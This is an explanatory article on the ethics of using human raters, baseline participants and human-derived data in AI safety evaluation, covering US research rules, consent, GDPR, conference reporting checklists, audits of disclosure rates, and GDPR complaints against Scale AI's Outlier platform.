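# Human Raters and Human-Derived Data in AI Safety Evaluation: Recruitment, Consent, Pay and Reuse

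## Who counts as a human subject, and what consent requires

AI safety evaluation tests AI systems for harmful behaviour and for abilities that people could misuse. Some of it is fully automatic, with one program posing questions and another scoring the answers. Much of it still depends on people, who are involved in four ways.

Some people in AI safety evaluations are raters, also called annotators, who label or score a model's outputs, for example by marking a chatbot's reply as toxic or harmless. Others are participants, whose own behaviour, performance or opinions are measured, such as volunteers who argue with a chatbot about politics and then report whether they changed their minds. A third group provides a human baseline for comparison with the machine, such as programmers who do the same tasks as an AI agent under time pressure. A fourth group, who may never hear of the test, are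 the sources of human-derived data, such as people whose faces appear in photographs used to check whether a recognition system works equally well on everyone.

Research ethics developed around medicine, where patients in a trial are easy to tell apart from the research team. In AI work the distinction is much less clear, and it depends heavily on the word "about" in a US regulation.

### The Belmont principles and the Common Rule

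The US rules came out of the scandal over the Tuskegee syphilis study, which ran from 1932 to 1972. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021), a study of the ethics of online piecework in language research, recounts how the Tuskegee researchers recruited 399 poor Black men with a false promise of free healthcare. The researchers left the men untreated even after an effective treatment became available. Congress responded in 1974 by creating a national commission, which published its Belmont Report in 1979. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps the text online as *Read the Belmont Report*.

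The commission settled on three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. The duty to obtain consent comes from this principle. Beneficence means avoiding harm, and making a study's possible benefits as large and its possible harms as small as they can be. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gains from it. The commission warned in particular against choosing people because they are easy to reach or easy to manipulate. That warning is awkward for crowdwork platforms, online services such as Prolific or Mechanical Turk that connect researchers with paid workers or participants. Shmueli and colleagues note that researchers took to these platforms because they are cheap, fast and convenient. Many Mechanical Turk workers live in poorer countries.

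In 1991 the government turned the principles into a regulation, the Common Rule. HHS and 15 other agencies adopted the same text, according to AmeriCorps (2022), the federal agency for national service. The current wording is in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), and two of its definitions largely determine who counts as a human subject.

Research is a systematic investigation, "including research development, testing, and evaluation", with the aim of producing or adding to generalizable knowledge. An AI evaluation can therefore be research, depending on its purpose. A human subject is a living individual "about whom" a researcher does either of two things:

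- obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person, and then uses, studies or analyses it;
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information, with or without any contact.

Interaction includes plain communication, so posting a task on a crowdwork platform is enough.

Participants in a persuasion test are human subjects on any reading. The programmers in the baseline group very likely are too, because the team records and analyses how well they performed, even though it cares mainly about the machine. People whose data appears in a test dataset are the least likely to know about the test, and they often have the least protection under US research rules. The rule defines private information as information about behaviour that a person could reasonably expect nobody to observe or record, or information that the person gave for a specific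 purpose and could expect to stay private, like a medical record. A photograph posted publicly usually falls outside this definition, and the rule separately exempts later research on identifiable private information that is publicly available.

Raters are the hard case.

### Whom the rule binds

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023) write in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that, in practice, the rule applies only to institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow it. Nearly all US universities apply it to all their research on people, whoever funds the work. A company that tests its own model with its own money usually doesn't have to follow it.

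Companies sometimes give a second reason for staying outside the rule, which is that their work serves to improve a product and so is not research as the rule defines it. McKee (2023), who works at Google DeepMind, calls this the "non-generalizable" defence in *Human Participants in AI Research* and finds it weak. He argues that generalizing to a wider population is only one of the aims research can have, and that many AI companies profess goals well beyond better products, such as making AI safe for humanity. He seems right, at least for safety tests whose results a company publishes for others to learn from. But even if such tests count as research, the rule would not cover a privately funded company, because it would still not meet the funding condition.

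The remaining ethics review is voluntary. Microsoft Research set up its own ethics review programme in 2013, and Google DeepMind set up an internal review committee in 2019. McKee counts both among a new class of ethics bodies outside the official framework. Shmueli and colleagues note that if universities had to treat every rater as a human subject, their researchers would face delays that competitors in industry do not.

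### What an ethics board does

For research the rule covers, the main safeguard is the ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. It must have at least five members, including at least one who works mainly in science, one who works mainly outside it, and one with no tie to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest in a project do not take part in its review. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and the institution's officials cannot overrule a rejection. It can also send someone to observe how researchers obtain consent, and can halt a study that has caused unexpected serious harm.

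To approve a study, the board has to find that the researchers have kept risks to subjects low, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits, and that the choice of subjects is fair. It also checks consent and privacy. Under HHS's text, the board should leave out of its risk assessment the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy. A board can therefore consider whether reading violent chatbot replies will distress the raters, but not whether the finished model will be dangerous to other people.

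Many studies with raters or survey respondents do not need a full review, because the rule exempts several kinds of low-risk research. Surveys, interviews and tests are exempt if the researcher records the answers in a way that does not readily identify anyone, or if disclosure could not reasonably damage a person's legal position, finances, job prospects or reputation. "Benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree beforehand are also exempt. They must be brief, harmless and painless, and the researcher must have no reason to expect that people will find them offensive or embarrassing. Playing an online game qualifies, but reading hate speech for hours probably would not. This second exemption does not cover deception unless the person has agreed in advance to be misled, so it could not apply to a study like the one on Reddit that tested AI-written arguments on forum users who did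 not know they were in a study.

According to HHS's guidance *Exempt Research Determination*, the regulations do not specify who decides that a study is exempt and do not require a second person to be involved. HHS's research protection office recommends against leaving the decision to the researcher, because of the conflict of interest, but accepts that an institution might let researchers fill in a yes-or-no checklist, file it and start work at once. The guidance cites the rule's older numbering, but the revised text gives boards authority over exempt research only in the few categories where limited board review is a condition of exemption. Kaushik and colleagues write that researchers cannot make the decision unilaterally and that an IRB has to certify it, and Shmueli and colleagues list self-exemption among the common misconceptions. This is mostly right as a description of university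 practice, but it is stricter than the regulations.

The rule against researchers exempting their own studies from review normally comes from their institution. Under Ohio State's *Exempt Research* policy, for instance, every study with human participants goes to a review board unless the university's research practices office finds that it is exempt. Someone else makes the decision because researchers gain the most from skipping review, which makes them poor judges of whether it is necessary.

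### Information about the rater, or only from the rater

Whether raters are human subjects depends on how one reads the phrase "about whom" in the definition of a human subject. Every rater gives researchers information, but that information need not be about the rater. Kaushik and colleagues propose that a rater is a human subject only if the researchers analyse information about the rater to reach their general findings.

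A worker might read 200 chatbot replies and mark each one as toxic or not. The research team adds up the marks and reports how often the model produces toxic text, so the finding is about the model. The team also holds some information about the worker, such as an account number for payment, but doesn't use it in the analysis. Under this test, she is not a human subject, and her role is closer to that of a temporary member of the research staff.

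Now suppose the team also asks for each worker's age and compares how often younger and older workers call the same replies toxic. The workers do almost the same task, with one extra question, but the team now analyzes their marks as evidence about how people of different ages judge language. This makes the workers human subjects, and the study needs a review or an exemption.

Workers are human subjects in some published studies but not in others. In one experiment that Kaushik and colleagues describe, workers wrote questions about a passage for 15 cents each, and some could earn another 15 cents for every question that fooled an AI model. These workers were human subjects because the researchers analysed how the two set-ups changed their behaviour. Workers who tag parts of speech to train a language model are not human subjects.

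The argument for the test starts from the premise that a task should belong to the same category whoever performs it. Researchers often label their own data, so either the researcher and the hired worker are both human subjects or neither is. Nobody thinks that a researcher who labels her own data is experimenting on herself. If supplying information for a study were enough to make someone a subject, every laboratory assistant in medicine would be one, which Kaushik and colleagues call absurd.

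This argument is convincing for tasks with a right answer, like marking the verbs in a sentence, but less so for rating toxicity. A team that wants to know how the public would react to a reply cannot do the labelling itself, because it needs other people's reactions. The researcher and the rater are then no longer interchangeable.

Shmueli and colleagues point out that a person's judgment of what counts as hate speech can reveal her politics, and her emotion labels can reveal her mood. Even on factual tasks, Mechanical Turk automatically gives researchers the time each worker took. Shmueli and colleagues rate the risk of exposing sensitive information as low for factual labelling, medium for subjective labelling and for scoring text, and high when workers write text. They also cite University of Washington guidance that asking people what they think about something usually yields information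 about them. On that reading, a toxicity rater may be a human subject even if researchers don't ask her age.

University boards disagree as well. Kaushik and colleagues quote Whittier College's board as saying that questions about "things, products, or policies" may fall outside human subjects research. Its example is interviewing students about cafeteria menus. Loyola University's board counted any study as human subjects research if the researcher would publish the data and the methods involved either interaction with participants or access to private information about them. The same toxicity study could need a review at one institution and not at the other.

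The broadest position is that all crowdwork is human subjects research. Kaushik and colleagues overstate Shmueli and colleagues' view by attributing this position to them. Shmueli and colleagues call the matter a "gray area" and add that some universities send every crowdwork study to a board as a precaution. McKee comes closer to the broad position. He defines participants as living individuals who "provide or contribute information to researchers", which includes raters because it omits the word "about", and he argues that recent harms to crowdworkers are a strong reason to include them. By contrast, McKee reports that the author checklist of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology, treats human annotators as distinct from human subjects.

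Kaushik and colleagues do not deny that raters can come to harm, but they argue that labour protections should deal with it. Disputes over pay and conditions, like the complaints about Scale AI's rating platform Outlier, would then be matters of employment and workplace safety. This helps a platform worker only as far as labour protections actually cover her. If neither an ethics board nor an employer is responsible for her, settling whose rules apply does not make her safer. Shmueli and colleagues mention a case from well before today's chatbots, in which annotators of broadcast news reported nightmares about the task and their employer arranged activities to relieve the stress. A crowdworker at home may have nobody to report such problems to.

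### Splitting one study into two

Kaushik and colleagues themselves identified a loophole in the "about" test. Suppose one team pays workers to write or label text, trains a model on the result, and publishes the dataset with a code in place of each worker's identity. The team has analysed nothing about the workers, so it may not need review. A second team then uses the dataset to study the workers. It has had no contact with them and holds no identifiable information, so it may not need review either. If a single team had done both parts, the project would have been human subjects research.

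Several groups released question-answering and language-inference datasets with coded worker identifiers. Geva and colleagues later used such datasets to show that models trained on text from one set of workers did poorly on text from others, and they trained further models to guess which worker had written a given text. Nobody seems to have intended to avoid ethics review, since questions in AI research often arise only once the data exist.

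Replacing names with codes limits what later users can do to a worker, but it doesn't change how the first team treated her, which nobody reviews. The codes also have to hide who she is. Shmueli and colleagues warn that a raw Mechanical Turk identifier also served as the worker's identifier elsewhere on Amazon, so a web search for it could turn up her product reviews and, through them, her name. A dataset with raw identifiers contains identifiable private information and falls under the second half of the definition of a human subject.

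Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "releases" to the regulation, so that researchers who release information about people would need approval, as well as those who use, study or analyse it. This change looks workable and would cover public datasets, but not a team that keeps its data private and files separate protocols for collecting and analysing it. For that case, they suggest that boards review a whole portfolio of related studies at once. This requires researchers to foresee questions they often have not thought of yet, so it would depend on them returning to the board each time their questions change.

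### The elements of informed consent

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in a study after learning what it involves. The Belmont commission divided it into information, comprehension and voluntariness. A complete consent form that nobody can understand fails on comprehension. Payment can undermine voluntariness if it is so large that people take risks against their better judgment, a problem the commission called undue influence.

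Under the Common Rule, a researcher has to tell each subject:

- that the study is research, its purposes, how long it will take and what will happen;
- any foreseeable risks or discomforts;
- any benefits to the subject or to others;
- alternative procedures or treatments, where they exist;
- how far the researchers will keep identifying records confidential;
- for studies above minimal risk, whether there is compensation or treatment in case of injury;
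- whom to contact with questions or about an injury;
- that taking part is voluntary, and that the subject may refuse or stop at any time without penalty;
- for studies that collect identifiable private information, whether researchers might strip the identifiers and reuse or share the data without asking again.

Consent information must start with the key facts, in language the person understands. The list doesn't include pay for taking part, but McKee adds it to his own list and also wants researchers to tell people if they are helping to develop an AI system. The last item matters most for AI evaluation, where a set of ratings may be used for years in tests that nobody had planned when the raters signed up.

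Full disclosure can ruin some experiments. For example, people who know that a chatbot is trying to change their minds may resist it. The Belmont commission allowed researchers to withhold information only if the study requires it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is a plan to debrief people where appropriate. The rule sets stricter terms for waiving consent altogether. A board may do so only if the study poses minimal risk, could not practicably be done otherwise, and does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare. If the study uses identifiable information, it must also be impracticable to do the study without that information. Subjects should hear the relevant facts afterwards whenever appropriate.

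### Contracts, terms of use and data protection

Under a work contract, the rater owes the client labels and the client owes the rater money. A research subject owes nothing and can stop halfway, and McKee recommends paying her for the time she has put in. The Common Rule also prohibits researchers from asking her, in a consent form, to give up legal rights or release them from liability for negligence. Both kinds of agreement can apply to the same person, since paying a human subject does not make her only a contractor.

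Contracts can also undermine what consent is meant to protect. McKee worries about the imbalance of power when the researcher is a technology company, which has a commercial interest in the result and far more money, legal help and public relations skill than any participant. A company studying a new language model may ask participants to sign a confidentiality agreement before they begin. Even if the agreement lets them report harm, its legal language may leave them too afraid of a lawsuit or of losing their pay to speak up. McKee reports no cases of this, so it is an argument about incentives, though a plausible one. It is especially relevant to safety testing, where the person who signs may be the first outsider to see a model misbehave.

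Accepting terms of use is an even weaker form of consent. In 2014, researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published an experiment in which they had altered the emotional tone of users' news feeds to see whether moods spread. They argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data use policy, which mentioned "research" in a list of internal operations. Critics replied that academic standards require clear communication about the study itself. The policy falls well short of the requirements listed above because it did not describe the experiment's purpose, length or risks, or explain how to leave it.

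The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires anyone who handles personal data to have a legal ground for doing so. Personal data is any information relating to an identifiable living person. The regulation covers companies and universities, including some outside the EU that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Consent is one of six legal grounds; others include a contract with the person, a task in the public interest, and the organisation's own legitimate interests. A university may therefore ask a volunteer for ethical consent to join a study but rely on the public interest as its legal ground for storing her answers.

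A rater who changes her mind has different rights under the Common Rule and the GDPR. The Common Rule lets her stop taking part, but its basic elements of consent don't include a right to have her data deleted. Under the GDPR, if consent is the legal ground for using her data, she can withdraw it at any time, as easily as she gave it. Earlier uses remain lawful, but further use on that ground has to end, and she can usually demand erasure unless it would seriously impair the research. If the ground is public or legitimate interest, she has no legal consent to withdraw and has to object instead. Whatever the ground, she can ask for a copy of her data and ask why the organisation is using it, who receives it and how long it will be kept, although EU countries may narrow this right for research.

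European law also takes a wider view of what information is about a person. In the 2017 Nowak case, about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that an examiner's comments relate to the examiner as well as to the candidate. By the same reasoning, a rater's toxicity labels are probably her personal data as long as the organisation can trace them to her, even in a study that only scores the model. Once the data are truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies, and she can no longer see or withdraw her labels.

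## What papers and model reports disclose

Readers depend on a study's paper, or on the developer's report for a commercial AI model, to learn whether raters gave consent and what they earned. Two research communities now require authors to complete a checklist about the people in their studies, and researchers have audited thousands of papers to see how often they include this information.

### The NeurIPS and ACL checklists

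NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has had a checklist since 2021. Authors print the questions and their answers at the end of the paper. *MEMARENA* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), a paper on a benchmark that tests how well AI assistants remember and protect a user's conversations, includes the completed checklist. Two of the 16 questions deal specifically with research participants. One covers the instructions they received and any pay. The other covers the risks to them, whether the researchers disclosed those risks, and whether an ethics board or similar body approved the study. NeurIPS also reminds authors that its code of ethics calls for at least the minimum wage "in the country of the data collector". Neither of the two questions covers how the researchers found participants or who the participants were.

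The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) goes further. Its conferences share a peer-review service, ACL Rolling Review, whose checklist dates from 2022 and draws largely on the NeurIPS one. Authors who used annotators or participants have to answer whether they reported or discussed:

- the full instructions, including any warnings about risk;
- how they recruited and paid people, and whether the pay is adequate for someone living where those people live;
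- whether and how they obtained consent from the people whose data they use;
- whether an ethics board approved the data collection or found it exempt;
- the basic demographic and geographic characteristics of the annotators.

Under the guidance, authors should give the payment for each task, including bonuses, and explain how they estimated the time it takes and why they consider the wage fair. For consent, the guidance gives the example of stating whether the instructions explained to crowdworkers how the researchers would use their data. Authors should also state whether people described their own characteristics or the researchers inferred them.

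An author can answer "No" to any of these questions and still publish, as ACL Rolling Review accepts a "No" that comes with a good reason. It rejects submissions without review if they systematically fail to give either reasons or the sections where reviewers can find the information. The questions are therefore about openness, and a team that skipped ethics review can answer properly by explaining why.

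At first the answers served only peer review. In June 2025, ACL Rolling Review's notice *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that organisers would publish the completed checklist as an appendix to each accepted paper. The requirement starts with EMNLP 2025, one of the main ACL-family conferences, and extends to later conferences in the family. The organisers hoped that authors would think harder about their answers if everyone could see them. The appendix doesn't count towards the page limit.

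### Counts from 2015 to 2023

Before ACL had a checklist, most papers that used crowdworkers mentioned neither pay nor ethics review. Shmueli and colleagues examined all 6,776 papers accepted by three leading language-technology conferences between 2015 and 2020, and found 703 that used crowdworkers. Only 14 of those (2%) mentioned ethics review. Pay was mentioned in 122 (17%), including papers that said only that they had paid workers ethically. Many papers gave only the cost per task or for the whole dataset, which doesn't show what workers earned per hour. The share that mentioned pay rose from 7% in 2015 to 23% in 2020, with a dip in between.

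McKee used a language model to check 9,556 papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS (2021 and 2022) and AAAI (2021 to 2023). The model processed the papers in short sections and identified 838 that had collected new data from people. Of these, 25.8% reported ethics review, 17.5% reported consent and 24.6% reported pay.

These averages combine two conferences with very different reporting rates. At NeurIPS, 53.6% of the papers reported ethics review, 43.8% consent and 33.6% pay. At AAAI, the figures were 9.9%, 2.6% and 19.5%. Judging from the averages, AAAI supplied nearly two-thirds of the papers. NeurIPS already had its checklist in those years, which may explain part of the difference, but McKee had no earlier NeurIPS papers for comparison. He calls the exercise exploratory. After spot-checking the model's explanations, he removed a small number of papers that it had included by mistake.

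### The audits of June 2026

Two more detailed audits of ACL-family conferences appeared in June 2026. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) counted annotation tasks instead of papers, because a paper may use crowdworkers for one task and the authors' colleagues for another. They searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "human evaluation", and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fill in a form with 26 categories for each task it found. The audit covers 2,667 tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025.

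To test the model, Kunilovskaya and colleagues coded 72 tasks from 41 papers by hand and resolved their disagreements. The model matched the resolved answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human coders had matched each other (79.2%). The search probably favoured papers that emphasise their human annotation, so the team warns that its rates may be too favourable for the field as a whole.

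Papers usually gave some account of where their raters came from. Other details were much less common, although reporting improved between the first four years and the last four. These are the shares of tasks for which Kunilovskaya and colleagues found each detail:

| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the raters were paid or unpaid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| A specific amount of pay | 18.1% | 31.8% |
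| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The coding rules inflate two of the larger gains, in the reporting of pay and of education. When authors rated the data themselves, the model had to record the work as unpaid, which counted as reporting pay even if the paper never mentioned money. The model also had to count education as reported whenever a paper described its raters as experts. The share of tasks with expert raters almost doubled, from 19.2% to 37.2%, which could account for much of the rise in reporting of education. The rise in reporting of specific pay amounts is more convincing, because a paper counts only if it states a figure.

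Papers still rarely report raters' age or gender. Those on subjects like hate speech and bias, where a rater's background matters most, report demographics only somewhat more often than other papers.

Reporting was already improving before ACL introduced its checklist in 2022, so the difference between the two periods doesn't show that the checklist worked. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by dividing the number of details reported by the number that apply to that task. The average score climbed from 2018 to 2021, jumped slightly in 2022 and then grew more slowly than before. They found no evidence of a substantial immediate effect, and suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading. It may also have made reporting more alike across conferences, although ACL and NAACL, which started well behind EMNLP, were catching up before 2022.

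The most important finding for safety testing is that papers that use people to judge a model's output omit recruitment, pay, training and quality control more often than papers that use people to build a dataset. This gap lasted throughout the period, and the purpose of the task predicted reporting much better than the year of publication did. One possible reason for the gap is that authors often rate the outputs themselves without saying so. If so, some published evaluations rest on the judgment of people with a stake in the result, and readers cannot tell which ones.

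Kunilovskaya and colleagues did not record ethics review or consent. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, looked for ethics review. They narrowed 9,172 papers from 2023 to 2025 down to 1,891 in which people evaluated longer model-written texts, such as summaries or chatbot replies. Five readers coded 284 of these by hand, all from 2024 and 2025, and a language model coded the rest. Safety and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules) was one of the most common subjects in the hand-coded set, with 26 papers.

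Although the readers gave credit for any information at all, only 29% of the papers reported pay, 11% reported ethics review and 35% reported the platform or other channel that supplied the raters. The median paper reported 7 of the 20 items on the readers' list. Mei and colleagues expect most studies to report 15 or 16, since some items do not apply to every design, but only five papers reported more than 13.

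Some demographic information appeared in 71% of the papers, but this figure makes disclosure look more thorough than it was, because a paper counted even if it said only that its raters were graduate students. Education was the most common detail, at 48%. Gender appeared in 12% and country of residence in 9%.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that pay was reported for 63.3% of recent tasks, while Mei and colleagues found that it was reported in 29% of papers. Much of the difference probably comes from what each audit counted. Kunilovskaya and colleagues included dataset building, where reporting is better, and counted pay as reported when authors did the work unpaid. Mei and colleagues looked only at the evaluation of model outputs. Their figure is the better guide here because that work is closer to what happens in a safety test.

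Mei and colleagues also found that reporting barely changed between 2023 and 2025, but this finding relies on the language model's coding. The model agreed with the human readers about ethics review on 88% of 125 test papers. If only about 11% of papers mention ethics review, a program that always answered "no" would do about as well. The hand-coded figures are much stronger evidence, but that sample ends before EMNLP 2025, so it can't show whether publishing the checklists made a difference.

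Even people who study reporting can overlook pay and ethics review. Mei and colleagues offer a model paragraph, based on their own study, as the minimum that a paper should report. It describes the five annotators and their training but mentions neither item. The annotators were also authors, and the team explains elsewhere in the paper why it needed no review, but anyone who copied the paragraph would leave out two of the 20 items. The conference also published their completed checklist as a separate file beside the paper.

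### Answers that do not inform

Readers may learn little from a completed checklist. Zhang and Ma used a language model to grade the AI assistants' answers in their benchmark, and three people labelled a sample of those answers to check the grading. In the NeurIPS checklist, Zhang and Ma answered "Yes" to both questions about people. They wrote that the three annotators were unpaid, understood the scope of the task and faced minimal risk, and that the team did not seek ethics review.

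The "Yes" on ethics review is defensible if read literally. NeurIPS asks whether the paper describes the risks, whether the researchers disclosed them, and whether they obtained approval. A paper that reports having no approval has, in a sense, described that. But anyone who counted the "Yes" answers to estimate how many studies had gone through review would count this one too. The explanation is candid and useful, but the "Yes" alone doesn't show whether the researchers obtained approval, which matters most.

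The lack of pay may also conflict with the minimum wage in the NeurIPS code. Few people would object if the three raters were colleagues who helped for an afternoon, but the rule would seem to apply if they were strangers recruited for the job. In the checklist, Zhang and Ma describe the raters only as independent, so readers cannot tell whether it applies.

*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for checking chatbots' factual claims, discloses more about its raters. Three undergraduates majoring in linguistics had an hour of live training, watched a 15-minute video and then worked for under seven hours. They gave informed consent and received $200. The university's ethics board reviewed the plan and ruled that it was not human subjects research.

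This ruling fits badly into ACL's question, which mentions approval and exemption. The board looked at the study and decided that the rules did not apply, but "Yes" would suggest that a board had approved the study, and "No" that no board had looked at it. The decision is reasonable under the test that Kaushik and colleagues proposed, since the students' labels mostly served to assess chatbots. It is still open to dispute, because one of the paper's findings, that people agree more when they judge a reply claim by claim, is arguably about the annotators.

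Lewis and colleagues do not specify whether the $200 went to each student or was split among the three. If each student received $200, the rate was above $28 an hour, not counting the training. If they shared it, the rate could have been below $10. The paper adds that the pay met or exceeded local fair-wage standards, which suggests that each student got the full amount.

### Silence and non-compliance

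When a paper does not mention ethics review, an audit of the published text cannot show whether the team skipped the review or had it and did not report it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues make the same point about their own figures and do not treat missing information as evidence that something was not done.

Papers may fail to mention ethics review for innocent reasons. ACL Rolling Review tells authors to leave the name of the reviewing institution out of their first submission because it would reveal who they are, and some may forget to put the information back. Other teams label their own data, or learn from their ethics board that the rules do not cover the work. Experts also disagree about when a rater is a human subject, so the proper rate of ethics review in these audits is unknown, though it is below 100%.

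A statement that raters gave consent does not show that they understood what they had agreed to. Mei and colleagues point out that authors fill in checklists without outside validation and that peer reviewers rarely audit the answers. ACL Rolling Review can reject a paper over misleading answers if someone notices them, but a reader cannot tell a false claim of approval from a true one by reading the paper alone.

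The 11% figure therefore doesn't show that the other 89% of teams broke a rule. Missing information on pay is harder to excuse, because a team knows whether its raters were paid and can say so in a single clause, without resolving any dispute over legal definitions. Low reporting of pay is fairly good evidence of a lax reporting norm, though it doesn't show that the pay itself was low.

Auditors would need evidence from outside the papers to tell whether authors failed to comply with requirements or only failed to report that they had complied. A conference could ask a random sample of authors for the review board's letter and the payment records. Published checklists should make this easier, because authors now have to make a specific claim in public.

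### Developers' safety reports

A company that releases a report along with a new model does not have to submit the report to a conference, so it can avoid both checklists. The closest equivalent for such reports is STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025 for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under STREAM, a developer that compares its model with a human baseline should report who the people were, how it recruited them, what resources and incentives they had, and how they scored. A developer without a human baseline should explain why.

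These details affect how to interpret the result, because outscoring biology students working in a hurry is much weaker evidence of a model's ability than outscoring experienced virologists who had a full day. But STREAM mainly covers the quality of the evidence, so a developer could follow it closely and still leave readers unsure whether the people in the baseline had given informed consent.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) comes closer to research ethics. One item calls for evaluations involving human subjects to meet applicable requirements, including human subject protection, and to be representative of the relevant population. The word "applicable" weakens the part about protection, because a company outside the Common Rule may have few requirements to meet. The part about representativeness has no such limit. It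 is also stricter than ACL's question about demographics, which a team can answer in full even if its raters don't represent the relevant population.

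## Hired raters: Scale AI's Outlier platform

AI developers buy much of their human rating from outside companies, so raters often have no dealings with the company whose model they judge. One of the largest suppliers is Scale AI, a San Francisco company that runs the work platform Outlier. Outlier's workers write prompts, rank chatbot replies and correct model output in fields like coding and physics. They are independent contractors, and Outlier pays them by the task. The Vienna privacy group noyb put their number at more than 900,000 in its October 2026 statement *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*.

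Most of this work goes into training models, but clients can use the same tasks to test safety. A worker who picks the less harmful of two replies may not know whether the client will use her choice to train a model or to score one.

### From developer to rater

A developer decides what it wants rated. A vendor turns the request into tasks, finds workers and checks their work. A platform shows workers the tasks and pays them. At Outlier, the vendor and the platform belong to the same company. Elsewhere, an outsourcing firm employs the raters directly or hires them through a staffing agency.

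Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company to give clients a worker's name, location, biography, education and skills, to match her with projects or to show that it has confirmed her identity. The policy does not promise to tell her who the client is or what the ratings are for. Outsiders also have trouble identifying clients. noyb lists Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government as customers, based partly on press coverage of a leaked company database.

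The platform's owner used to be hard to identify. The July 2024 version of Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023) named Smart Ecosystem, Inc. as the responsible company and did not mention Scale AI. The postal address was Scale AI's, so a determined worker could have identified the owner. The 2025 policy names both companies.

Workers sometimes see more of what users write than those users would expect. Four contractors hired through Outlier and another training company, Alignerr, said they had repeatedly seen names, phone numbers and email addresses in conversations with Meta's chatbot, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. One of them found personal information in more than half of the thousands of chats they reviewed each week. Users had typed some of these details themselves, and Meta had placed others next to the chat. Eastern Eye's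 *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers* reports that contractors also described collecting material from social media, a task that someone who signs up to rate chatbot answers would hardly expect.

### The five complaints

On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI, each on behalf of one Outlier worker. Two went to the data protection authority in Austria, and one each to the authorities in France, Italy and the Netherlands. A company with a main office in the EU would normally answer to a single lead authority. Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that Scale AI has no such office, so each worker complained in the country where they live and work. The four authorities could therefore reach different conclusions about the same website.

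The first grievance is about trackers, pieces of code that report a visitor's activity to other companies. A capture of a worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026, made for the Dutch complaint, showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and five other services, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). One of the five was Fullstory, an analytics tool. The French complaint alleges that Fullstory logged cursor movements and typing, and sent requests over the network every few seconds. Reuters found references to as many as 19 trackers in the filings and reported that the activity records could be used to replay a work session, as Popular AI notes in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026).

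Captured traffic is good evidence that a tracker was running and that data left the worker's computer, but much weaker evidence of what the recipients did with the data. The alleged Facebook tracker is more awkward here than on an ordinary website because Facebook's owner, Meta, is a client of Scale AI and owns 49% of it.

The second grievance concerns identity checks by Persona, an outside firm. Scale AI's policy confirms much of the factual claim. When a worker signs up, and at regular intervals afterwards, the company and its contractors may collect selfies, video and images of her identity document, and use them to measure her face. They may keep the measurements for up to two years after she last uses the service. In the 2024 version, Outlier asked for proof of identity only "in certain instances" and did not mention measuring faces, so Scale AI has since either expanded the checks or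 disclosed more about them.

The third grievance is that four workers asked for a copy of their data and, according to noyb, received no answer. The GDPR gives a company one month to reply, with up to two more for complicated requests. This should be the easiest of the three to settle, because the only question is whether Scale AI replied. It also bears on the other two, because a proper reply would have identified who received the workers' data, and they would have had less need for a technical analysis.

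Scale AI rejected the complaints on 28 October, calling the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" in a statement to Reuters. It said it discloses its practices and that they require contributors' consent. It also said its tools verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential projects and ensure accurate pay. The company said it does not sell contributors' personal data. The group has asked the authorities to investigate and to consider fines. No decision was public by early December 2026.

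### Whether workers can refuse

The claim of disclosure is at least partly right. Scale AI's policy mentions cookies, pixel tags, face measurements and the sharing of personal information with social media and advertising networks. A worker who reads it carefully would learn that the company collects and shares personal data, but probably not that a tool might log her typing.

The claim of consent is much weaker. The company's own 2025 policy gives a legal ground for each use of personal data in Europe, and none of those grounds is consent. For identity checks, the ground is the company's "legitimate interest" in preventing fraud and misuse.

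Scale AI also has a separate tool for recording workers' screens on some projects, described in a notice it published on 19 August 2026. Popular AI reports that the company expressly does not rely on consent for this tool either. The tool takes a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes records video. It can capture other browser tabs and private notifications, but not sound or webcam footage. Workers switch it on themselves, but those who refuse cannot start or continue paid sessions on the monitored projects. They can still work on others. An automated detection can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screenshot.

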